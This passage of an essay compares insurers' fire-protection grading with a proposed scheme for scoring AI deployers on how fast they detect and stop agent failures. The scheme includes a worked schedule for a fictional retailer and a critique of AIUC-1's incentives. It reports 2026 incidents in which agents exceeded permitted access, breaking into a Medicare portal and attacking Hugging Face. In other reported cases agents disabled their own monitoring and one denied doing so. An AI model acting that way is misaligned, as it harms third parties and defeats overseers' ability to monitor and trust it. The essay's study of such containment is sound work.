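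The estimate would support grading building codes only if the grade had caused the city to adopt or enforce the code. To justify fire suppression grades, researchers would have to show that cities improved their fire protection because of the grades, and that the improvements reduced losses by more than they cost.

The Charleston fire shows that codes and fire crews protect buildings in different ways. After studying the fire, NIST made 11 recommendations and particularly emphasized adopting and following national building and fire codes. It called for sprinklers in all new furniture stores and in existing ones with more than 2,000 square feet of display area. Sprinklers can control a fire before the first engine arrives, and a city could require them without adding firefighters.

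### Rating cities on their losses

An insurer can avoid some of the argument about what to inspect by looking at a city's fire losses. In the 1940s, according to the Tax Foundation, Texas's fire insurance department gave each city direct credit for reducing its losses. Texans could also roughly calculate how much a planned improvement would save on premiums before work began. Authorities in other states sometimes adjusted rates for cities with exceptionally high or low losses, but the Tax Foundation found their basis for doing so obscure.

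A credit for low fire losses would reward a city for anything that reduced them, including fire prevention, even if its engines and water mains stayed the same. The city would gain nothing from buying equipment that didn't reduce losses, and it couldn't earn the credit with borrowed nozzles or false training records.

But serious fires are rare, so a small town's fire record depends heavily on luck. Longley-Cook noted that a well-protected house might cost only 8 cents a year to insure for each $100 of its value. If half of that paid for losses, and every loss were total, the house would burn down once in 2,500 years on average. A town with 2,500 such houses would lose an average of one a year. If the fires are independent of each other, the town has about a 37 percent chance of losing none in a given year and a 26 percent chance of losing two or more. Over ten years it would lose ten on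 average, but it has roughly a one-in-four chance of losing either six or fewer or at least fourteen.

A company that runs one AI agent would have a similar problem. A year without a serious failure might mean that its controls are good or only that nothing tested them.

Large cities have enough fires for their losses to be informative. For homeowners insurance in the 1990s, insurers generally rated cities of more than 250,000 people on their own loss experience instead of ISO's grading, according to VonSeggern and colleagues. Atlanta's old Class 2 grade was also based on losses.

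This practice could confuse anyone who read the class as a grade. Almost every insurer in Michigan listed Detroit as Class 2, which was a code for a city with its own rates. No other city in the state had such a low number, so Detroit seemed to have the best fire protection in Michigan, but its fire losses were high. VonSeggern and colleagues thought Detroit had a fine fire department, which suggests that much besides the department's quality can affect a city's losses.

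They proposed extending the use of actual losses to communities of 30,000 people or more, with up to ten years of data. To limit the influence of chance, they combined each community's record with the statewide average:

Relative premium = [Z × community ratio + (1 − Z) × state ratio] ÷ state ratio

The ratios include the community's own fire losses and the state's average for everything else. Z is the weight given to the community's record, which actuaries call its credibility. It equals √(number of fire claims ÷ 683), up to a maximum of 1, so a community with 171 claims gets a weight of about one-half. If its ratio is 50 percent and the state's is 80 percent, the combined ratio is 65 percent, and its premium should be 65 ÷ 80, or 81 percent of the average. Without this adjustment for chance, it would be 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5 percent.

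VonSeggern and colleagues based the threshold of 683 claims on practical experience rather than a theoretical study. They then applied the method to 15 Michigan communities. One Class 6 community had a relative premium of 0.887, about 11 percent below average, while one Class 3 community was 4 percent above average. The simple average is 1.01 for Class 3, 0.94 for Class 4, 1.03 for Class 5 and 1.01 for Class 6. The sample is too small to rank the classes, but it again shows no sign that Class 3 had the smallest losses.

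They also saw a benefit for public policy, because a community that knew its losses could choose its own remedy, such as buying fire trucks, restoring run-down neighborhoods or dealing with an unusual hazard like brush fires. But a council can't tell from its loss record which of these to do. The record also responds slowly. If a city with steady losses halved them this year, its ten-year average would fall by only 5 percent.

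### A score built from claims

ISO now has a competitor in the Fire Loss and Mitigation Evaluation Score (FLAMES), which predicts how costly fires will be in each ZIP code. The advisory organization AAIS (2024) developed FLAMES, which took effect in Florida in January 2021 as part of an AAIS homeowners insurance program.

To build the score, AAIS combined fire departments' incident reports with five years of insurance claims. It also examined data on fire stations, hydrants, traffic, weather, crime, vacant buildings and the age of the housing. It used a generalized linear model, a common statistical tool in insurance, to estimate how much each factor contributed to fire losses when the others stayed the same. AAIS then converted the results into points, scored every ZIP code, and set the boundaries so that each class contained roughly the same amount of insured property nationwide. This avoided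 a problem with its previous system, which put the vast majority of homes in the best of three groups.

AAIS criticizes the older systems for counting firefighters, engines and hydrants when it is unclear how these lead to smaller claims. It traces assumptions about the distance to a fire station back to the horses that once pulled steam engines. A retired California fire marshal told AAIS that a five-minute response at full gallop came to about 1.5 miles, and the FSRS still uses that distance for engines. AAIS concedes that some of these rules of thumb might have empirical support, but complains that they don't separate risks finely enough for a modern insurer.

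AAIS shows that its score, FLAMES, separates high-damage from low-damage areas better than the existing classes do. But those classes appear to be AAIS's own three groups, which are easy to improve on, so the comparison doesn't establish that FLAMES beats ISO's score. FLAMES also leaves out how often fires happen, at least for now. AAIS started with severity because fire crews can affect the size of a loss only after a fire has begun. This makes FLAMES closer in purpose to a protection grade than a city's total losses are. But an insurer also needs to know the frequency of fires, which can change a great deal. By AAIS's figures, residential fires in the United States fell by half between 1980 and 1998.

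The two companies' products have become somewhat more alike, as Verisk now also sells insurers a fire protection score for individual home addresses. A fire chief can still plan improvements around ISO's published points, but AAIS explicitly does not intend FLAMES as an assessment of fire departments, and a ZIP code may include areas outside a department's control. If the FLAMES score depends on vacant buildings or crime, a department that improved its response might not see the score change much until the improvement showed up in claims.

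## How could an AI deployer's ability to detect and contain failures be scored?

ISO judges a fire department mostly by its staff, equipment and records, because it cannot start a real fire to test the crews. Grading AI deployers would be easier, because a grader can make an agent fail on purpose with little effort and use good logs to see when the failure began and when somebody stopped it.

### What to measure

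Five measurements describe most of what happens once an agent has begun to fail:

| Measurement | Best evidence | Who could check it from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures detected | Planted faults, audits of randomly chosen actions | An auditor with access to the logs |
| Time to detect | Logs of the first harmful action and the first alarm | An auditor who planted the fault |
| Time to stop | Unannounced drills | The model provider, if the agent runs on its servers |
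| Share of actions reversible | Trial reversals | Banks and others that handle the transactions |
| Time to notify those harmed | Incident records | The people notified |

The share of failures detected is the hardest to measure, because a company's records contain only the failures that somebody noticed. A grader can instead plant faults and count how many the company catches, but it needs to plant a lot of them. If a retailer catches all of 20 planted wrong refunds, its true detection rate could be as low as 86 percent, since a retailer with that rate would catch all 20 about 5 percent of the time. If it catches all of 60, its true rate could be as low as 95 percent by the same standard.

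An audit of past actions gives another estimate of the detection rate. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 refunds a month and the retailer's monitoring correctly flags 60 of them as wrong. An auditor checks a random 1,000 of the other 9,940 and finds 2 more that were wrong. That suggests monitoring missed about 20 errors in total and caught 60 out of 80, or 75 percent. But with only 2 errors in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be between 45 and 96 percent.

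The grader also has to count false alarms. A monitor that flagged every refund would catch every wrong one, but the staff would soon stop reading its alerts.

Time to detect runs from the first harmful action to the first alarm that reaches someone who can respond. To measure it, a grader needs records of what the agent did. *Response to Consultation*, a submission by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) to the international Financial Stability Board, recommends recording the tools an agent used, the permissions it exercised, any human approvals and the resulting actions. AIUC advises against relying instead on the agent's written reasoning, which may not match the steps the model took.

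Time to stop runs from the alarm until the agent can do no more harm, including the time people spend deciding. A grader should measure it separately from time to detect because the two can differ widely, as in a recent case described by OpenAI (2026). During a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents from two companies took unauthorized actions on the real internet. The test started on July 25, and the institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, so detection took up to three days. Staff then contained the activity within about an hour. The institute told OpenAI, whose model was involved, on August 3, six days after detection.

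An unannounced drill is the best test of stopping time, because a company that knows the date can have its best engineer waiting. Some drills should also last hours. Trout and colleagues warn that procedures for handing a problem to a human may work in isolation but fail under prolonged manipulation.

The grader should also test barriers instead of accepting a description of them. In another test, Irregular, a security testing firm, told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access. But a configuration mistake had given them access, and one model broke into a real website whose name happened to match that of its fictional target. An inspector who looked only at the test's design would have given Irregular credit for isolating the models.

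Some of an AI agent's actions are easier to reverse than others. A retailer may be able to cancel a refund before the bank pays it out, but nobody can recall a confidential file once a stranger has read it. A company can prove its claims about what it can reverse by reversing a sample of test transactions.

Time to notify is the easiest to check from outside, because the people harmed know when they were notified. Public records such as the AI Incident Database, which lists incidents with dates and links to press reports, also help. A grader could also count how often outsiders discovered a failure before the company did. AIUC wants financial institutions to record how they detected each incident and how long detection took, which would make such a count possible.

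Model providers could supply some of the remaining evidence. Trout and colleagues want providers to share data such as which model version a customer uses and whether human checkpoints work as designed. A provider could also see when a customer's agent stopped sending requests during a drill.

### Why the standard should depend on exposure

Suppose a retailer's agent starts to issue 200 wrong refunds an hour at $50 each, which costs $10,000 an hour. If the failure continues at the same rate,

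Loss = hourly loss × (time to detect + time to stop)

A retailer that takes six hours to detect the failure and half an hour to stop it loses $65,000, while one that takes half an hour for each step loses $10,000. The slower retailer would save $30,000 by halving its detection time, but only about $4,200 by cutting its stopping time from 30 minutes to 5. If both could recover 40 percent of the money, their losses would fall to $39,000 and $6,000.

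Speed matters even more when a failure grows. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 700 agents eventually took part, joining steadily as the attack went on. If each retailer's refund losses started at $10,000 an hour and doubled every hour, the slower one would lose about $1.3 million and the faster one about $14,000.

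A single time limit for all deployers would make little sense. If a small shop's agent could lose only $100 an hour, a response of six and a half hours would cost $650, probably less than paying somebody to watch the agent overnight for a week. Even the faster retailer's response would be far too slow for a payment company that could lose $1 million an hour.

Fire grading solves this problem with the needed fire flow, which sets a higher requirement for a paint store than for an office. An AI schedule could use a needed response time:

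Needed response time = tolerable loss ÷ maximum hourly loss

If the retailer can tolerate a loss of $20,000, it has two hours to detect and stop the failure. Only the faster retailer meets that standard. The formula also works for harm in other units. If a hospital's agent could expose 5,000 patient records an hour and the limit were 500, the hospital would have six minutes. People could hardly respond that fast, so the hospital would need an automatic cutoff.

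The maximum hourly loss should be based on what the agent is permitted to do, because past losses may be a poor guide to the next failure. AIUC suggests suitable indicators, including the maximum value and speed of the transactions an agent can make and the number and sensitivity of the records it can reach. A deployer could then meet the standard by restricting the agent, just as a fire-resistive building needs less water than a wooden one. If the slower retailer capped refunds at $2,000 an hour, it would have ten hours to respond, and its usual response time of six and a half hours would be enough.

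The tolerable loss is harder to set. The grader would have to set it by a fixed rule, because a deployer that chose its own figure could make its response look better by choosing a large one. For the company's own losses, the limit might be a share of its capital, but a rich company shouldn't be allowed to expose more patient records than a poor one.

A schedule also shouldn't copy ISO's practice of basing a city's requirement on the building with the fifth-highest needed fire flow. For a bank with forty AI agents, that rule could leave out the four most dangerous ones.

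### An illustrative schedule

The following schedule is the author's own illustration. No insurer or standards body uses it, and its weights are judgments, since there are no loss data from which to estimate them. A deployer would first have to meet three minimum requirements:

- an inventory of all its agents, including those it is only testing, with their permissions and the person responsible for each
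- a way to stop each agent that staff have tried in the past three months
- logs of each agent's actions, kept for at least six months where the agent cannot change them

A deployer that missed any of these would be in Class 10 whatever its score. Otherwise it could earn up to 40 points for detection, 40 for containment and 20 for recovery. Its total would determine its class on the same scale as the FSRS.

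Larkfield, a fictional online clothing retailer, runs the refund agent from the example and has a needed response time of two hours. The schedule allows half of that for detection and half for stopping the agent. It allows three days for notification. As with ISO's credit for water supply, a deployer that misses the standard gets partial credit, so if it takes four hours to do something that should take one, it gets a quarter of the points.

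| Item | Maximum | Larkfield's result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults detected | 15 | 18 of 20 | 13.5 |
| Time to detect | 15 | 30 minutes | 15 |
| Monitoring that the agent cannot alter, with an alarm if it goes silent | 6 | No alarm for silence | 3 |
| Audits of randomly chosen actions | 4 | Every month | 4 |
| **Detection** | **40** | | **35.5** |
| Time from alarm to stop | 20 | 4 hours | 5 |
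| Someone always on duty with authority to stop the agent | 10 | Nobody | 0 |
| Ability to cut off the agent's accounts and any agents it controls | 10 | Worked in tests | 10 |
| **Containment** | **40** | | **15** |
| Harmful actions reversed in tests | 10 | 60 percent | 6 |
| Time to notify those harmed | 7 | 6 days | 3.5 |
| Records of incidents and near misses, with fixes retested | 3 | Complete | 3 |
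| **Recovery** | **20** | | **12.5** |

Larkfield has good alarms, but the employee who receives them must find a manager before switching the agent off. The schedule deducts half the difference between the detection and containment scores as a penalty for this divergence. Larkfield's points add up to 63, which would put it in Class 4. The difference between its two scores is 20.5, so it loses 10.25 points and falls to 52.75, which is in Class 5.

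If the on-call employee had authority to stop the agent and could do so within an hour, Larkfield would get all 40 points for containment. Its deduction would shrink to 2.25 and its score would rise to 85.75, enough for Class 2. The refund failure would cost it $15,000 instead of $45,000. Perfect detection without that authority would raise its score only to 55.

The schedule probably exaggerates this improvement because it counts the employee's authority twice, once directly and once through the shorter stopping time. An insurer with enough claims data could check whether the authority should earn separate points. One reason to keep them is that a few drills a year might never test what happens on a night when nobody in charge answers the phone.

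A stricter schedule could set a minimum score for each area, so that strength in one could not offset weakness in another. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes scoring a deployment on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. In high-risk settings, each score must reach its own threshold before the deployment can go ahead. Larkfield would fail if the illustrative schedule required at least half the points in each part, because it has only 15 of 40 for containment.

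Saparning's approach seems too harsh for the refund agent. Detection and stopping times add together in the loss formula, so Larkfield's quick alarms still save money even though it is slow to act on them. The approach makes more sense where a single uncontrolled failure could kill someone. Alarms are useless if nobody can stop the agent, so the illustrative schedule makes a tested way to stop it a minimum requirement.

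### What would a grade have caught at OpenAI?

Several OpenAI incidents in 2026 are a harder test than a fictional retailer. OpenAI was running its own agents for research and testing, so it was both the deployer and the model provider.

On June 19, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On September 10, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public.

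OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the breach and at least another 29 to report it. Australia's prime minister said the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). The agency's staff found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office didn't hear for nine days. A grader should therefore give little credit for a notice sent to an inbox that nobody checks urgently. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* covers the government's side of the response, including how agencies share information and escalate incidents.

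A deployer that performed like this in a test would score badly on the illustrative schedule. If it earned no points for the share of faults detected or the time taken to detect them, and took 29 days to notify those affected, it would get at most 48.7 points, which is Class 6, even with full marks for everything else.

But the grade would have been low beforehand only if the grader had tested for this kind of failure. An inspector who planted errors in OpenAI's commercial products could have missed an internal research agent that entered someone else's server. Dollar losses would also have been a poor guide. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent read patient records or personal information, so the financial loss may have been small even though the monitoring failure was serious.

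OpenAI had warnings before the main attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company on June 27 to suspicious activity by agents in a cybersecurity test, and that on-call staff decided the test could continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. The main attack began on July 8. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were responsible.

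The alarm on June 27 came 11 days before the main attack. The on-call staff seem to have had the power to stop the test and to have decided against it. A divergence deduction seems suited to this failure but might have missed it, because OpenAI could have earned full points for the staff's authority and might have done well in a drill with an obvious emergency. To catch this weakness, a grader would have to plant an ambiguous warning and see whether anyone investigated it before letting the agents continue.

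In October, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. One agent then denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An inspector who visited the week before would have found the monitoring in place and might have given it full credit.

The illustrative schedule's remedy is an alarm that goes off when monitoring stops reporting. Fire graders already give points for something similar in dispatch circuits. A grader could switch off a monitor without warning and time how long someone takes to notice. The denial is also a reason to take evidence from logs the agent cannot edit and never from the agent's own account.

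A grade would not have made the agents behave better, but it might have exposed some of these weaknesses before the incidents and led to faster disclosure. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. In September OpenAI promised a voluntary framework for reporting them. A grading schedule could give points for meeting a fixed reporting deadline even where the law sets none.

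### How current frameworks compare

Companies can already follow several frameworks for managing AI risk. Most cover parts of detection and containment, but they are better at showing whether a company has a procedure than how well the procedure works in an emergency.

AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents published by AIUC, comes closest. It has more than 50 controls, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, and AIUC repeats technical tests every quarter between annual audits. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC lists the controls it would apply to an agent that might make an unauthorized refund:

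- restrictions on which tools the agent can use (D003.1)
- limits on the rate or value of transactions (D003.2)
- records of each tool call (D003.3)
- human approval for sensitive actions, as an optional addition (D003.4)
- an independent test that attempts unauthorized actions (D004.1)

These controls would make a wrong refund less likely, limit its cost and leave a record of it, but they would not by themselves show whether Larkfield needs one hour or four to stop the agent. AIUC tells the Board that staff should be able to pause an agent or put it into a safe state, and that someone should test whether the intervention works. A timed drill would fit well into the quarterly tests.

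Zeltser also points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent," so the company seeking certification decides what counts as one and which of its agents to include. A company could seek certification for only its safest agent. The inventory in the illustrative schedule is meant to prevent this, but a grader would still have to check it for missing agents, perhaps by comparing it with the company's bills from model providers.

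The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is guidance and doesn't lead to certification. It encourages organizations to document hazards, measurements and controls, but Saparning notes that it sets no thresholds. Larkfield could use it to decide what to monitor but not to judge whether its response is fast enough.

A company can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, which covers its system for managing AI, while AIUC-1 covers the agent itself. (This ISO is the international standards body, not the insurers' organization that grades fire departments.) A certificate could show that Larkfield assigns responsibilities and reviews incidents, and the auditor's findings on both would be useful to a grader. But a well-documented process can still require the on-call employee to wait for a manager before acting.

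The EU's AI Act overlaps with the schedule's minimum requirements. Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk AI systems must assign competent people to oversee them, monitor the systems' operation, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must report serious incidents immediately.

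The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment to the Act had postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including these duties, to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. They also won't cover many agents that could lose a lot of money. A refund agent, for instance, is unlikely to count as high-risk, because that category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The Act requires deployers to act quickly once they have found a problem, but it sets no limit on how long they may take to find it.

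The EU also has a code of practice for model providers, signed by OpenAI, that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, another of OpenAI's 2026 incidents, in which its agents filled a German wiki, fits neither category cleanly. A schedule that scored only legally reportable incidents would have the same gap, so a grader should also look at near misses.

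### How quickly a grade expires

A deployer can replace the model behind its agent overnight, whereas a city's water mains change little in a year. The new model may fail in ways that the deployer's monitoring has never had to catch. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company began limited internal use of a model designed for long tasks and saw failures that its existing tests had not captured. It paused access, built new tests and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access. A detection grade based on the old tests would have been little evidence of how well the company could detect the new model's failures.

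Even yearly inspections may be too infrequent. Trout and colleagues write that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold in a year, so an agent inspected in January could be doing very different work by December. They recommend repeating technical tests about every quarter and auditing the full set of controls every year.

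Some changes should prompt a new test before the next quarter. AIUC's list includes a new model or provider, different instructions or safety settings, additional tools, wider permissions, a larger scale of use, and a serious incident or near miss. AIUC recommends retesting only what the change affects, if the company can show that the rest is unaffected.

Under the illustrative schedule, parts of the grade would therefore expire at different rates. If Larkfield switches models, its results for planted faults and detection time are out of date, because they depend on how the agent fails. The on-call employee's authority doesn't change, and the share of refunds Larkfield can reverse probably doesn't either, unless the new agent uses different payment tools.

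Suppose Larkfield has fixed its containment problem and earned 85.75 points, and the grader cancels its credit for planted faults and detection time on the day Larkfield changes models. Its score would fall to 43 points, and it would drop from Class 2 to Class 6 until it passed a new test. A penalty that large could lead Larkfield to keep an old model with known faults, even when the new one is safer. The grader could reduce this risk by letting the old grade stand for 30 days while it retests the agent, if Larkfield lowers the hourly refund limit in the meantime. With a limit of $1,000 an hour, Larkfield would have 20 hours to catch and stop a new kind of failure before losing $20,000.

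## Who could do the grading?

Testing AI agents every quarter would require regular access to a deployer's logs and staff, and somebody would have to pay for it. Insurers pay for fire grades. The NBFU was their own organization, and ISO earns its money from insurers, while a city pays nothing for its survey. AIUC instead charges the companies it certifies.

### Why cities couldn't shop for a grade

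The NBFU and ISO graded cities for insurers' use, so they didn't need a city to order a survey or agree with the result. A mayor who disliked the city's class could improve the fire department or complain, but couldn't hire a more generous grader. ISO lost no fee when it moved Charleston from Class 1 to Class 3.

Letting cities choose their graders would probably have inflated grades even if every grader were honest. Suppose a company deserves 77 points and needs 80 for the next class. Suppose also that graders' scores vary randomly around 77, with a standard deviation of 4 points. A single grader would give the company 80 or more about 23 percent of the time. If the company hires three graders and shows insurers only the best score, its chance rises to 54 percent.

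A grader paid by the company it grades also has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, a field experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. The auditors' reports became more accurate, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't isolate the effect of who paid the auditors, but insurers could copy the whole arrangement for AI deployers.

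Insurer funding has weaknesses too. It removed a reason for ISO to be lenient, but it didn't stop Brooklyn Park from borrowing equipment for its inspection. It could also make a grader too demanding, because insurers benefit from a better fire department and taxpayers pay for it. ISO still needs the cooperation of fire chiefs, who hold most of the records. Verisk says measuring fire protection requires trust from the fire service. It conducts about 10,500 surveys a year in person and 9,000 remotely, and the remote ones have a response rate of only 74 percent.

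### Public and nonprofit graders

Four kinds of organization could grade AI deployers:

| Grader | Who pays | Likely bias | Access to logs | Technical skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers' bureau | Insurers | Toward losses that insurers cover | In return for cheaper insurance | Would have to hire AI specialists |
| Firm hired by the deployer | The deployer | Leniency | By contract | Often strong |
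| Public body | Taxpayers or a levy | Political pressure | Could be compulsory | Hard to recruit on government pay |
| Nonprofit auditor | Donors, grants or fees | Toward funders' priorities | Voluntary | Strong in a few organizations |

A public body could have the legal power to demand records, which no private grader has. A state could grade deployers itself, as North Carolina does with fire departments, or check a private grader's results, as Texas does with ISO's. The Texas system seems easier to copy for AI, because a state could check a sample of grades without hiring enough engineers to test every agent. Political influence would still be a risk. The insurance commissioner who asked ISO to review Atlanta was planning to run for governor, although the review may have been justified.

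Some nonprofits already have the technical skill. METR, for instance, evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* Another nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), works on auditing the companies that build the most advanced models. Four people from AVERI co-wrote the July 2026 proposal with Trout.

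But evaluating a few model developers is a much smaller job than grading thousands of retailers, banks and hospitals. ISO's fire grades cover more than 39,000 areas. Testing that many deployers every quarter would take 156,000 tests a year, about 15 times the number of surveys ISO conducts in person. Donors are unlikely to pay for that indefinitely. If a nonprofit charged deployers instead, it would have the same reason as a commercial firm to be lenient.

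Still, a grader can charge the companies it tests and stay credible. Underwriters Laboratories charges manufacturers for testing their products, and its mark has remained credible for more than a century.

### How AIUC certifies an agent

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in funding from investors including Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, had been Anthropic's first product hire, and another founder, Rajiv Dattani, had been METR's chief operating officer, according to Goldman. By September 2026 AIUC had raised $40 million (Neely 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

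A company that wants AIUC-1 certification starts with a gap analysis, in which AIUC compares the company's safeguards with the standard and estimates the work needed. AIUC then spends several rounds trying to make the company's agent fail. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview with Kvist and Dattani, the host suggested certification costs five to six figures, and Kvist called that range broadly correct. The certificate lasts a year, and the company has to accept new technical tests every quarter.

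AIUC and an outside auditor split the work. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Sensiba, an accounting and advisory firm, lists Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind among the other auditors. Sensiba itself has provisional accreditation while it completes an audit under observation. Auditors must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of a company's policies and operational controls.

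With that access, an auditor could also time a shutdown drill at little extra cost.

AIUC updates the standard every quarter, which gives it an advantage over ISO, whose newest fire schedule dates from 2012. A consortium of security leaders advises it. Members include Salesforce, JP Morgan and Oracle, according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author also belongs to the consortium. Dattani said that Anthropic's deputy security chief was deeply involved. These people know how agents fail, but some of their employers sell agents or models that the standard covers, so they might resist a requirement that would make those products look bad.

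Kvist acknowledged that an attacker can break into any system with enough effort, and that how much testing is enough depends on what customers want and will pay for. Letting customers decide is reasonable for a product they buy voluntarily, but a grade that insurers use to compare companies would need a fixed minimum amount of testing. Otherwise, a deployer could look safer by buying fewer tests.

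### The ElevenLabs policy

In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, became the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. The policy covers data leaks, unauthorized advice and false statements that cause financial loss, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). Traditional insurers carry the risk. ElevenLabs refers to "leading insurers" without naming them, and its announcement doesn't include the premium or coverage limit.

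AIUC put ElevenLabs's agents through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, an average of 417 per category. Even if the agents had passed every test in a category, their true failure rate on such tests could be as high as 0.7 percent. ElevenLabs concludes that the tests confirmed its agents' "robustness for enterprise deployment," but it doesn't report how many tests the agents failed.

These tests mainly show how well the agents resist failure. ElevenLabs also monitors calls and can end unsafe conversations automatically, which should help with containment. To grade containment, AIUC would have to let some failures through and time the response.

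ElevenLabs also tells customers that agents built on its platform are up to 75 percent of the way to certification, and one customer completed the process in four weeks. The platform's built-in filters can work for every customer, but a protection grade shouldn't transfer as easily from the platform to its customers, because a property company that uses a voice agent around the clock, for example, still needs somebody who can stop it at 3 a.m.

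### How much does AIUC stand to lose?

Critics object that AIUC has too many roles. It writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC also accredits the auditors, whereas an accountants' institute sets the rules for SOC 2, a common security report. The company seeking certification picks its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business.

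The number of roles may be less of a problem than the source of the money, as a comparison with fire grading suggests:

| Task | AIUC-1 | Fire class |
|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | AIUC, with advisers | ISO |
| Test or inspect | AIUC | ISO |
| Collect other evidence | Auditor chosen by the company | ISO |
| Issue the result | AIUC | ISO |
| Pay for the work | The company being certified | Insurers |
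| Pay insured losses | Traditional insurers | Insurers |

ISO has nearly as many roles as AIUC, but a city can't take its business elsewhere. AIUC can lose a customer by failing it.

The closest precedent is credit rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid agencies to rate those bonds, which contributed to inflated ratings. Kvist replies that a rating agency like Moody's had no direct financial stake in whether the bonds were repaid, whereas AIUC has a stake in its customers' insurance. A grader that has to pay for failures has a good reason to test strictly.

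But AIUC pays for failures only indirectly. Dattani explained that it would become a managing general agent, a firm that insurers authorize to arrange and underwrite policies for them. The insurers would pay the claims. They would pay AIUC according to their underwriting profit, so large losses would reduce or eliminate its income. Kvist added that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses, which would put it out of business.

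An example with invented terms shows how weak this incentive could be. Suppose AIUC gets 20 percent of the underwriting profit, and a risky applicant would pay $50,000 for certification and $100,000 in premiums. If the applicant's expected losses are $150,000, accepting it lowers the insurers' profit by $50,000 and AIUC's share by $10,000. AIUC still gains $40,000, before the cost of testing. On these terms, it would gain from certifying any applicant whose expected losses exceeded its premiums by less than $250,000.

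A larger profit share or lower certification fees would strengthen the incentive. The threat of losing its insurers might also matter more to AIUC than one year's income. But that threat works slowly, because serious failures are rare and insurers may tolerate early losses. TBPN Digest reports that Kvist expects AIUC to lose money at first while it collects data. Insurers might therefore struggle to tell an expected early loss from one caused by lax testing.

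AIUC has even less at stake when a certified company doesn't buy insurance through it, because if that company's agent fails, AIUC loses some reputation but no underwriting income. Dattani thinks almost every valuable use of AI needs independent testing but that some don't need insurance.

AIUC's help for small customers creates another conflict. Dattani said one had only two or three employees, and AIUC worked closely with it to put the required safeguards in place and fix problems found in testing. This probably made the customer's agent safer, but it also meant AIUC was judging work it had helped do. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends that the people reviewing a high-risk AI system be functionally independent. A separate team, or better, a separate firm, could do the final test.

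AIUC also has a stake in the July 2026 proposal. The lead author, Trout, works for AIUC, as do three other contributors, including Kvist and Dattani. The proposal recommends regular audits and technical tests, which AIUC sells. But it also recommends that advisory bodies such as ISO write the rating schedule and accredit auditors. If insurers followed that advice, AIUC would lose some of the control that its critics worry about.

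The rules for certifying AI management systems offer another partial remedy. According to iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), certifiers must manage conflicts of interest and meet liability and financing requirements. An outside accreditor could apply similar rules to AIUC-1.

### Other companies that could grade

Verisk is an obvious candidate because its ISO subsidiary already has inspectors and a grade that insurers use. Insurers would also keep paying for the grades, so deployers couldn't buy better ones. But ISO's inspectors know hydrants and fire trucks, and its schedule for grading fire protection changes far too slowly for AI. Verisk could write the AI schedule and hire a technical firm to run the tests. It would have to choose the firm itself, because deployers could otherwise pick a lenient one.

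Insurance firms could also do their own grading. Testudo and Armilla sell AI liability insurance as coverholders, firms that can write policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's. Testudo can offer up to $9.25 million of cover per customer, backed by Apollo, Atrium and QBE, according to Atrium. Armilla (2025) names Chaucer among the insurers behind its policy. In November 2026 Cowbell launched an AI agent policy for small and medium-sized businesses (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

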